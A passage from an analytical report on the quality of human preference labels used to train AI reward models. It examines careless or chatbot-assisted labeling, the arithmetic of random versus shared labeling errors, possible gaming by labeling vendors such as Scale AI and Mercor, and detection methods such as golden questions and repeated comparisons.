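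The dismissals support the third prediction, since contributors sometimes replace their own judgment with software. If Prolific screens people better, the large gap between platforms also fits the idea that contributors reduce their effort to what someone checks, but different kinds of people may also join each platform. A proper test would change the checks or the pay on a single labeling project and measure the effect on the labels.

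### Has quality fallen over time?

A set of bad labels may have been bad from the start, so detecting a decline in quality requires applying the same test to the same kind of work at different times. No lab or vendor is known to publish such repeated measurements for preference labels, although a lab could easily collect them by mixing the same few hundred comparisons into its projects every month.

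The closest public substitute is a decade of studies of Mechanical Turk. In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) tested more than 1,300 people on the platform in 2024. Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers passed all five attention checks, one of which asked whether someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Shimoni and Axelrod also asked each real question twice, in different words. Among workers recruited without restrictions, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.11 on average. Among "Master" workers, whom Amazon selects on past performance, the average correlation was about 0.7.

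Ordinary workers had done well in a 2019 study that Shimoni and Axelrod cite. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* also cites evidence that incoherent, inconsistent and implausible answers have become more common since 2015. These studies used different questions and standards, so their results are not repeated measurements of the same thing, but together they indicate that answers on the platform got worse.

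This may partly be because different people were answering. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* notes that since 2018 more workers from abroad have got into studies meant for people in the United States. A platform's data quality can fall this way even if no individual becomes less careful. Something similar can happen within one project. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), annotators who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

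In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), the same three students labeled seven batches of 500 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. All three were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

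Two of the students started giving the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention, and the fifth batch coincided with university deadlines. The students earned an hourly rate, so a piece rate cannot have caused the decline. Rushing does not explain it well either, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had leveled off. Tweet length also explains little, since longer tweets were hardly more contentious than short ones.

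Timing mattered more than anything else Abdulmumin and colleagues measured. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute, and 65 when they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time share a similar state of mind. But three people who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another, but it could not stop them from talking. If they talked, some of the agreement within a minute was not independent, and part of the drop at longer gaps was honest disagreement.

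### Bad instructions and honest disagreement

Contributors who work conscientiously can still produce poor labels. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems of American data workers. Small details of the task can also affect labels. Slides from *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a course on survey methods, describe an exercise on hate speech and offensive language in which a different form raised accuracy by two percentage points. They also cite evidence that a person's judgment of one item depends on the items that came before it.

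Careful labelers also disagree about preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that a comparison usually has no single true label. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used public collection of preference labels.

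The low agreement in HH-RLHF doesn't show that 39% of those labels came from careless people, because agreement could be that low even if every annotator was careful. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only 63% of the time. If careful people split 75 to 25 on a typical pair of answers, two of them would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

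Wu also found that people may not hold these preferences very firmly. He had 50 people on Prolific choose between chatbot answers and explain each choice, but in a fifth of the trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

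Some participants may have noticed the swaps and not bothered to complain, since 40% showed some sign of noticing. Either way, their explanations for the swapped answers were as long as the explanations for their own answers and took as much time to write. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a contributor meant the choice.

### What random labels cost

Suppose 80% of careful people would prefer answer B. Liu and colleagues treat a careless label as a coin flip. If half of the labels are careless, B wins

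0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

of the comparisons. B still wins, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 30 points to 15. In the standard formula for reward models, its score advantage falls from about 1.39 to 0.62.

The lab can compensate by buying more labels. With n labels, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 50/√n points. For B's lead to be twice that large, the lab needs about 11 labels if everyone is careful and about 44 if half of the labels are random. At $4 a label, the cost of being fairly sure about this pair rises from $44 to $176. Labs seldom buy that many labels for one pair, because a reward model learns from many pairs at once, but they still need roughly four times as many labels across the whole dataset if half are random.

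A contributor who deliberately picks the worse answer does twice as much damage as one who flips a coin, because each hostile label cancels out a careful one. If a quarter of the labels were hostile, B would again win 65%. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and the arithmetic supports that, since one saboteur among 300 contributors would lower B's share only from 80% to 79.8%.

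Experiments show that reward models can tolerate many random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels picked the better answer 84.3% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. Its accuracy was 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random and 75.7% when half were. With entirely random labels, it scored 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained with half its labels random kept three-quarters of the original advantage over guessing. It lost less accuracy on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

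Accuracy can miss some of the damage because it measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score. Wu also measured the gap between the scores, using two small reward models trained on HH-RLHF with some of the labels swapped. Swapping 25% of labels should do as much harm as randomizing 50%, since a random label is right half the time, so arithmetic suggests the gap would halve at 25%. It halved at 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which a lab could easily overlook.

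Training weighs the reward model's scores against a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point, so a smaller gap between the scores of better and worse answers changes the main model less. Wu tested a simpler use of the scores, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. As he swapped more labels, the chosen answers got worse, and with half swapped they were no better than random picks. But the damaged reward models still gave the chosen answers higher scores when there were more to choose from, so a lab that relied on those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

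These models are far smaller than the ones labs use, and the larger one was less affected by the swaps. HH-RLHF also contains a lot of disagreement even before the swaps, so the exact thresholds probably do not apply to a lab's own data.

### When many contributors make the same mistake

Coin flips shrink the lead of the better answer but do not reverse it. A shared habit can. Take the tenant's lease, where the shorter answer, B, is the correct one. Suppose 65% of careful contributors prefer B, but 30% of all contributors don't read the lease and always choose the longer answer. B then wins

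0.7 × 65% = 45.5%

of the comparisons. The reward model learns that people prefer A, and training pushes the chatbot toward telling tenants they owe six months' rent. In this example, the result reverses once more than 23% of contributors always pick the longer answer.

Buying more labels makes this worse. With 10,000 labels, chance would typically move the result by only half a percentage point, so the lab would be almost certain that people prefer the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about errors caused by conditions raters share. These errors push many labels in one direction on the same kinds of prompts, and the reward model learns them as if they were real preferences.

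Length is a likely basis for such a habit because contributors can see it without reading. A model can also learn to prefer longer answers when contributors have no such habit. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped. The swapped set no longer contained any information, but the model still preferred longer answers. Random errors can therefore cause some bias in practice, which the coin-flip arithmetic leaves out.

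Errors on close calls do more harm than errors on easy ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Contributors who skim are likely to get the close calls wrong, since those take careful reading.

A popular chatbot can be another source of shared error. If 30% of contributors ask the same one which answer is better, its mistakes enter the data as if 30% of people had independently made them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers resembled one another more than the rest did. They also differed in content, with 11% asking for drone operators to delete personal data, compared with 30% of the other answers. AI can also influence contributors who don't hand over the whole task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that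 annotators who saw an AI's suggestions moved toward its labels and did not save time.

A chatbot may still do better on the lease than a labeler who skims, but it is less useful when the lab wants to know what people like. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, give the example of an AI agent that answers a shampoo survey fluently and at length but has never used shampoo. Similarly, a chatbot can check the lease's notice period but has no experience of reading a cold reply as a worried tenant.

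Some shared errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, consistently shifting all the ratings along the scale left accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, about the same as with the original ratings. If everyone calls a slightly better answer "much better", they have still picked the better answer.

### Can filtering or robust training repair the damage?

If a lab knows what share of its labels are random, it can undo their average effect:

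true share = (observed share − half the random share) / (1 − random share)

When half of the labels are random, an observed 65% becomes (65% − 25%) / 0.5, or 80%, the correct figure. Some robust training methods build in a similar correction. But the correction doubles any error due to chance along with the signal, so the lab still needs about four times as many labels.

The same formula fails on the lease example. If the lab wrongly assumes that the careless 30% choose at random, it calculates (45.5% − 15%) / 0.7, or about 43.6%, which is further from the true 65% than the uncorrected 45.5%. To recover the true figure, the lab would have to know that these contributors always choose the longer answer, and then divide 45.5% by 0.7.

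Tests of robust training often use the easier kind of error. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares several methods on three public datasets after flipping 20% or 40% of the labels. Wu argues that such methods depend on being able to identify the pattern of errors, and that preferences shaped by how a task is presented do not fit the usual assumptions.

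A lab can also look for individual labels that seem wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to find labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries. Reversing those labels produced a better model on both datasets. But the method relies on the reward model being right more often than the labels it reverses. In the lease example, the reward model has learned to prefer A, so the method would reverse the careful contributors' labels.

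Removing careless workers is more direct, but it can be expensive. Shimoni and Axelrod found that excluding workers who failed the four easier attention checks raised the average correlation between a worker's repeated answers only from 0.11 to 0.16. Requiring workers to pass all five checks helped more, but it excluded over 80% of them, and the correlation was still below 0.5. A researcher who pays everyone, including the excluded workers, would need about six times the budget to end up with the same number of usable workers.

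All of these repairs work better if the lab already has some labels it trusts. Wu could statistically detect the damage from swapping even 10% of labels by using a clean reference. Much larger errors can go unnoticed without one, as happened with a scoring bug that Wu describes in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

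## Do labeling vendors game the labs that pay them?

Labeling vendors have let in unqualified people, paid for nonsense and recruited far more workers than they had work for. No published evidence shows that a vendor knowingly sent a lab false quality figures. A lab can't tell from bad labels alone whether the vendor deceived it or lost control of its own workforce.

Vendor gaming means improving the figures a lab uses to judge a vendor without improving the labels. A manager who knowingly sends a lab an inflated quality score is gaming, but if she believes the score, the problem is poor quality control. It is less clear whether a vendor is gaming when it avoids finding out something it would have to report, such as how many of its experts hold the degrees they claim.

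### What labs judge vendors on

A lab can count the labels a vendor delivers, time the delivery and record how many labels pass its own review. The lab also pays for the contributors' qualifications, which are harder to observe. Mercor (2026) says in an engineering post that it bills labs and other clients "for access to the best global talent".

Label Studio's *How to choose a human data provider* describes a buyer who asks three vendors for bids and gets the same claims from each: more than a million contributors, 98% accuracy and delivery within 48 hours. The company behind Label Studio also sells data services, so it gains if buyers distrust its competitors' numbers. Even if the 98% figure is true, it may not show how well contributors handle hard tasks. If nine tasks in ten are easy and contributors get all of those right, they can get a fifth of the hard ones wrong and still reach 98%.

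"Accuracy" is even less informative for preference labels, because careful people disagree. A vendor can measure how often contributors agree with its own reviewers. But if the reviewers also skim the tenant's lease and favor the longer answer, a contributor who skims will score well, and one who reads page three will look inaccurate. The vendor's score then rises as the labels get worse, and its managers may never realize it.

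The table lists ways a vendor could look better without selling better labels. "Inferred" means the incentive exists but the evidence discussed here includes no confirmed case.

| What the lab sees | How it could improve without better labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Deliver careless or machine-written labels along with the rest | Former workers say a vendor paid for such work; the vendor says it removed it before delivery |
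| Speed | Give tasks to whoever is free and review fewer of them | Inferred |
| Acceptance rate | Learn what the lab's reviewers look for and polish only that | Inferred |
| Trial results | Use the strongest contributors for the trial and weaker ones afterward | Inferred |
| Stated expertise | Accept people's credentials without checking them | Former workers describe it |
| Workforce size | Recruit people for whom there is no work | Documented, but the motive is disputed |
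| Vendor's own quality score | Use easier test questions or more lenient reviewers | Inferred |

Quality could fall after a trial even if the vendor is honest. Suppose a lab orders a trial of 200 comparisons, and the vendor assigns it to its ten best contributors, who label 5% of tasks carelessly. The lab is pleased and orders 20,000 comparisons a month. Each contributor can label 400 a month, so the original ten can handle only 4,000. The vendor gives the other 16,000 to 40 less experienced people, who are careless 20% of the time. Across the whole order, 17% of comparisons are labeled carelessly, more than three times the rate in the trial.

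A vendor that planned from the start to use its best people only for the trial was gaming the lab. Running out of good people later was not gaming unless the vendor let the lab go on believing the trial was typical. Label Studio warns buyers about capacity "staged for audition conditions", so people in the trade recognize the risk, but a warning from a company that sells trial projects is not evidence that any vendor has done it.

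### Large workforces with little work

The best-documented inflated figure is the size of the workforce. Mindrift, the vendor that advertised thousands of near-identical jobs, celebrated on its chat server in July 2025 when membership reached 10,000. Tasneem, a South African member, told Arends and Cleary, "There is definitely not enough work for 10,000 people." Mindrift pays only for accurately completed tasks, so a contributor waiting for work costs it almost nothing.

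Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks vendors use the numbers to attract large technology companies. Dinika says some workers have formed cooperatives to sell labels themselves but failed to win clients because their pools were too small. The sociologist Antonio Casilli thinks the recruitment drives are also aimed at investors, who see the advertisements on LinkedIn.

Mindrift gave Arends and Cleary a more ordinary explanation. It said it needs many contributors because they typically work only a few hours a week, and it posts the same role in many places because it recruits worldwide. Mindrift promises on its website that a client who asks for 50 cybersecurity experts will find them already vetted. That would be useful if the 50 were still available. Mindrift would be gaming its clients if it led them to mistake the size of its pool for the number of people who can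 start work.

Mercor's figures are easy to misread in the same way. The company claims a network of more than five million experts, but Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reported that Mercor had recruited 50,000, about 1% of that number.

### Google's "Bulba Experts"

The main case of suspected vendor gaming concerns Scale AI and Google. In June 2025, Inc. magazine used internal Scale documents to investigate a program called "Bulba Experts", which produced training data for Google's chatbot. Bulba was apparently a code name for Bard, which became Gemini.

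Scale was supposed to staff the program with experts in the relevant fields. Landymore writes in Futurism that its contributors instead flooded the program with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Landymore says this lasted 11 months but gives dates of March 2023 and April 2024, which are 13 months apart.

A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor as saying of Scale, "They had no authentication at the beginning." Another Scale team, which assigned contributors to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" on the queue manager's team, and those contributors spammed every task.

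The manager said there weren't enough people to track down the spammers. If each of the 800 spammers submitted 20 tasks a day and one reviewer could read 100, checking their work alone would have taken 160 reviewers. Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to recognize text written by ChatGPT.

Former contractors said many spammers got paid because Scale could not catch them all. A former contributor told Inc. that "people made so much money." Some of the spammers Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location.

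Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, disputed the story. He said the documents showed that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything.

His reply does not contradict the claim that Scale paid spammers. If Scale paid for gibberish and then threw it away, Scale lost the money and Google got clean data. In that case, contributors were gaming Scale, but Scale was not gaming Google. This defense requires that later checks caught the spam that reviewers had approved. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this, such as the share of submissions Scale discarded or a fresh review of the data Google received. The former workers were well placed to see the submissions coming in, but they may not have seen the data Scale delivered.

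The missing degree checks are harder for Scale to explain. Google had asked for specialists, and a fluent answer about chemistry from someone who never studied it could pass every spam filter. Scale misrepresented these people if it told Google that it had verified their degrees, but Google shares the blame if it never asked how Scale chose them. ArnoldIT, a blog by the technology consultant Stephen Arnold, argues that Google's managers relied on Scale and then kept their distance from the work, when closer supervision would have exposed the problem.

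Google remained a customer for more than a year after the period the documents cover, and decided to leave only in June 2025, after Meta invested in Scale. It may have stayed because the delivered data was good, because it never noticed the problem, or because it thought even flawed data was worth the price.

### How other clients judged Scale's data

Other clients did complain about quality. Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, hired Scale to identify objects in images. Robert Sun, one of Dexterity's founding engineers, told The Information that the labels seemed almost AI-generated. Dexterity still took a couple of years to switch suppliers. A lab might well tolerate poor preference labels for that long too, because their quality is much harder to see than that of image labels.

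TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* cites several sources who said that researchers in the unit training Meta's new models considered Scale's data low quality and preferred Surge and Mercor. The sources were anonymous, but the complaint is more persuasive than a competitor's would be because Meta had just spent billions on a stake in Scale.

*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had already been reducing its use of Scale before Meta invested. The spokesperson said OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide. This account is somewhat doubtful, because OpenAI's chief financial officer had said a week earlier that the company intended to keep working with Scale. The spokesperson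 questioned whether Scale could supply specialists for more advanced models, but did not accuse it of hiding anything.

Scale's competitors were blunter than its clients: The Verge's *Feeding the machine* reports that the heads of Surge, Mercor and Handshake all said Scale had quality problems before the Meta deal. All three were competing for Scale's customers, so their agreement adds little to what the clients said. When Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, accused Scale of losing its focus on quality, Scale replied that its "data quality metrics are at record highs", according to Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*. Without knowing how Scale defines those metrics, outsiders cannot tell whether the labels improved or only the scores did.

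In September 2025 Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reported revenue of just under $1 billion for 2025, more than the year before. Droege had by then shifted investment from labeling to building AI applications for companies and governments, so the increase is weak evidence about whether labs trusted Scale's labels.

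### A manager, his father and his brother

At Mercor, the private interests of the employee who managed the Anthropic account conflicted with those of both companies. According to Forbes, he recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars, which he recorded as bonuses. Mercor fired him. It says it recovered the money and that no customer lost anything.

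In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former colleague said that the project required PhD-level expertise in computer science and that the manager had his father do most of it. This matters more to a buyer of labels than the apparent harm to Mercor. Even if the father was well qualified, a lab that ordered work from a group of experts would unknowingly be getting mostly one man's opinions.

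Anthropic did not know about the payments, according to Forbes' sources. The scheme came to light in December 2025 because Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic on several projects. The published reports do not mention anyone noticing a problem in the data. The manager might have gone undetected for longer if he had kept the payments within the budget.

One former employee said the informal bonuses went on for most of 2025, and that most early staff knew and joked about them. Mercor had no payroll system that could pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them through Venmo. A Mercor spokesperson said the founders did not know about the practice. If so, the company had too little control over its own managers to know who was doing the work it sold.

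Mercor employees also suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past identity checks and work as contractors. If they were right, Mercor would have passed on false credentials that it believed were real.

### What clients can see and punish

Losing a large client can badly hurt a vendor. Silva, in SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that a single client sometimes supplies 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the big technology companies contract with several vendors at once. Appen, an older Australian vendor, got 80% of its revenue from five clients. By late 2025, its market value had fallen 97% from its 2020 peak, according to *Feeding the machine*.

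This ought to make vendors careful, but only if clients can judge the labels they receive. Suppose a lab pays $6 a label, of which the contributor gets $4 and the vendor keeps $2. If the vendor finds that a label it has paid for is worthless, it can deliver the label anyway and keep the $2, or pay someone else $4 to replace it and lose $2. An honest vendor therefore gives up $4 for each bad label, or $4 million for a million of them.

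Google reportedly accounted for $150 million of Scale's revenue. If a vendor kept a third of that, losing the account would cost it $50 million a year. Delivering a million bad labels would then pay off only if it raised the chance of losing the client for a year by less than 8 percentage points. Concealing bad labels would be foolish if the client regularly re-judges what it buys. If the client looks only at the vendor's own scores, the added risk of losing the account may be far below 8 points. The prices are invented, but the same comparison applies to any vendor deciding whether to replace bad work.

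Individual managers may be more tempted to game a lab than the vendor as a whole. Mercor told Gazetteer SF that it ties bonuses to individual performance, and a former employee described an account manager who was due several hundred thousand dollars in cash and shares. Someone in that position could collect a bonus for fast delivery and change jobs before the lab discovered a problem. No published evidence shows that this happened, and Mercor could discourage it by basing bonuses on later checks of label quality.

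Clients can also drop a vendor that becomes expensive. Appen's American workers on Google's AI project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. Silva doesn't establish that the raise caused the decision, but other vendors could reasonably conclude that paying more for careful work is risky if the client can't tell that the work is careful. Telus, another vendor, told investors that losing major contracts was a serious risk, and that the growing concentration of its clients might let them demand lower prices.

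Some labs can see more than the finished labels. According to *Mercor breach* (ajing, 2026), a blog post about reporting on data stolen from Mercor, contractors on OpenAI projects worked inside OpenAI's own software, and OpenAI set up two of its models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, to grade their work. If this is accurate, OpenAI did not have to rely on Mercor's own account of the work's quality. But a vendor could still coach contributors to write what the grading model scores highly, and the software would not reveal who was using a rented account.

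Scale also sells evaluations that show labs where their models are weak, in the hope that the labs will then buy the missing kinds of data from Scale. This conflict of interest gives Scale a motive to find weaknesses it can sell data to fix, but it is not evidence that Scale has rigged a test.

### Gaming or poor control?

Most of what outsiders know about Scale points to poor control. It lost money on spammers, told supervisors to look for AI-written text and tried to exclude whole countries. TechRepublic describes internal files with titles such as "move all cheating taskers", along with lists of people Scale had "mistakenly banned". Scale probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if it didn't care what it delivered, but with good control it would have made fewer mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees, one month after Meta's $14 billion investment* reports that when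 Scale made the cuts in July 2025, its chief executive said that it had "ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly". He was talking about the previous year, after the Bulba period, so his admission is only indirect evidence of poor control.

Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* has since described a more elaborate system, in which software estimates whether a chatbot wrote a submission, looks for unusual behavior and filters out gibberish. The company says it also matches contributors to projects using their background and past work. These checks address the failures that the former workers described, but Scale has an incentive to present them favorably.

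However, a vendor can police spam and still game its client. It might remove gibberish, which any client would notice, and leave in plausible answers from unqualified people, which few clients would notice. The claim that nobody checked degrees fits this pattern. It is the part of the Bulba case closest to gaming, because Scale must have known whether it was checking degrees but could honestly have underestimated the amount of spam. We would need to know what Scale told Google about those experts before calling it deliberate.

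The prediction that vendors optimize the figures they are paid on therefore has only modest support. Vendors advertise workforces much larger than they can employ, and at least one apparently supplied "experts" without checking their expertise. There is no evidence either way on whether vendors game the figures that matter most to a trained model, such as quality scores and trial results. If a lab's unannounced checks found the labels worse than reported, the lab would still need the vendor's internal records to learn whether anyone there had known.

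## How can a lab detect careless or automated labels?

A lab or vendor can compare a contributor's labels with answers it trusts, with the contributor's earlier labels, or with other people's labels. All three comparisons work worse for preferences than for facts, because careful people disagree about preferences.

### Golden questions

Suppose a vendor mixes ten golden questions into a contributor's work, each a choice between two answers, and requires at least eight correct answers. Someone who guesses at random fails about 95% of the time, while an honest contributor who gets 90% of such questions right fails 7% of the time.

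When the questions concern preferences, honest contributors may match the reference answer only 75% of the time, and the same test then fails 47% of them. In a group of 900 honest contributors and 100 guessers, it would remove about 427 honest contributors and 95 guessers.

A longer test misclassifies fewer contributors. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 26, only about 4% of guessers pass and 5% of these honest contributors fail. At $4 a label, the test costs $160 per contributor instead of $40. Someone who reads half the tasks and guesses the rest would still pass more than 40% of the time.

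Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using golden questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary tasks. To find them, they suggest selecting the comparisons where a reward model has the highest confidence, then having experts remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the existing label on over 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, because annotators can exploit a small set more easily.

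However, questions with very clear answers may be too easy. A contributor who skims can often reject a plainly dangerous answer but still miss the termination clause in a lease. A reward model can also be confidently wrong. If careless labels have trained it to score long answers higher, golden questions chosen from its scores may reward contributors who favor long answers, unless the experts notice.

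### How many checks does one contributor need?

*How Humans Help LLMs* and the golden-questions paper, which share some authors, treat preference labeling as a principal-agent problem. In the first, Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator reads a share η of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The company has to estimate η.

One method is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. The chance that the expert and the annotator agree is

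(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly both lean toward the same answer. If each has a 75% chance of preferring the same answer, c is 0.25. An annotator who reads everything then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who reads 80% of the comparisons agrees 60% of the time. It takes about 1,500 checks before this small difference is twice the typical variation due to chance.

A test that also accounts for how close each comparison is can do better. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test would do on four public datasets. It needed 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of them, and far fewer on the fourth, which had clearer answers. Monitoring someone who makes 1,000 labels a week might therefore take several hundred expert checks every week. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts make the labels,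 but would then need a way to check the experts.

They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice and seeing whether they choose the same answer. The chance of a match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. In their main calculations, δ is 0.02, so a careful annotator contradicts herself 1% of the time. Someone who reads everything would then match 99% of the time, compared with 89% for someone who reads 80% of the comparisons. About 40 repeats are enough to distinguish them by the standard that required 1,500 expert checks. Even if careful people contradicted themselves 10% of the time, about 90 repeats would do.

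Repeating a comparison is a good way to catch random labels, but it can miss the shared habits that do more damage to a reward model. A contributor who always picks the longer answer will pick it again, and one who asks a chatbot will often get the same advice, so both would look careful.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have been unsure, and dropping them gives more weight to people with firm opinions.

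### Paying for careful work

In both papers, the company announces how it will pay, and the annotator then decides how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The papers compare the company's payoff (the value of the labels minus what it pays) with what it would be if the company could observe effort directly. They assume that annotators dislike risk, so a careful person who might fail by bad luck needs higher pay to accept the job.

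They study two kinds of contract. A bonus contract pays a fixed amount plus a bonus for passing the test. A linear contract pays more for each check passed, with no pass mark. With a large number of checks, n, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(n log n) under the best bonus contract
- 1 / n under the best linear contract

Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces the shortfall by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that no contract improves at a faster rate than the linear one.

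The bonus contract improves surprisingly slowly with more checks. If annotators' effort never changed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially. But as the test becomes more precise, annotators well above the pass mark can skip some reading at little risk, and they will keep cutting back until their margin is thin. Some risk of failing by bad luck therefore remains, and the company has to pay for it. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found exponential improvement, but in a model where workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

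Liu, Cai and colleagues showed that the slower rate holds for a much broader class of tests, including some for written answers. They also point out that with bonuses, the company can choose the pass mark to keep effort near a particular standard. A linear contract gives it less control.

The number of checks matters in these models because people dislike risk. An annotator who cared only about average pay would work carefully even with a single check, as long as enough money depended on it. But few people who need the money for rent would accept that gamble.

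Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their theory with calculations on the four datasets, without paying any annotators. Repeats generally brought the company closer to the ideal than expert checks did, especially on the dataset with the most close calls.

Liu, Cai and colleagues ran an experiment with 90 annotators recruited on Prolific, who each chose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The golden questions looked like all the others for 45 of the annotators, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

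People who passed the ordinary-looking golden questions got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the instructed version, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the instructed version, but with so few people and questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. All nine comparisons had fairly clear answers, which many preference tasks lack.

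AI can make careful labeling more expensive to reward. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the cost can become prohibitive as AI improves, because workers can rely on its nearly perfect suggestions. Suppose careful reading takes $0.83 worth of a contributor's time and raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90%. A bonus of about $2 per correct answer would cover that time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and careful reading raises that to 97%, the bonus must be about $42. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes a payment scheme meant to avoid this problem.

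### Agreement between contributors

A vendor can also send each comparison to several people and score each person by how often they agree with the others. This requires no reference answers, but three labels per comparison cost three times as much as one.

Labelers may disagree only because a task is hard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers classified texts. A measure of their disagreement was 14 percentage points higher on the texts that AI models disagreed about most than on those the models disagreed about least. Vendors should therefore compare contributors on tasks of similar difficulty.

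In the same study, AI models agreed with the original human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another. The crowdworkers agreed with the original annotators less than the models did. A contributor who secretly uses a chatbot could therefore score higher on agreement than an honest one.

Copying from a single chatbot distorts the scores further. Suppose ten contributors label comparisons on which people split 75 to 25. Six judge for themselves, and four copy a chatbot that picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. The copiers always agree with one another and agree with honest contributors 65% of the time, so their average score is 77%. The honest contributors average 64%, so a vendor that drops the lowest scorers will remove them first.

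Accounts run by one middleman can produce equally misleading agreement without a chatbot, and they can share a list of golden questions. Suppose a vendor has 100 golden questions and gives each account ten, chosen at random. A team with 40 accounts, the number Mugo said Outlier had blocked, would have a 98.5% chance of seeing any given golden question. The team could probably identify the golden questions because they appear on several accounts, while most ordinary tasks don't. The vendor can keep writing new ones, but it has to pay experts to settle the answers.

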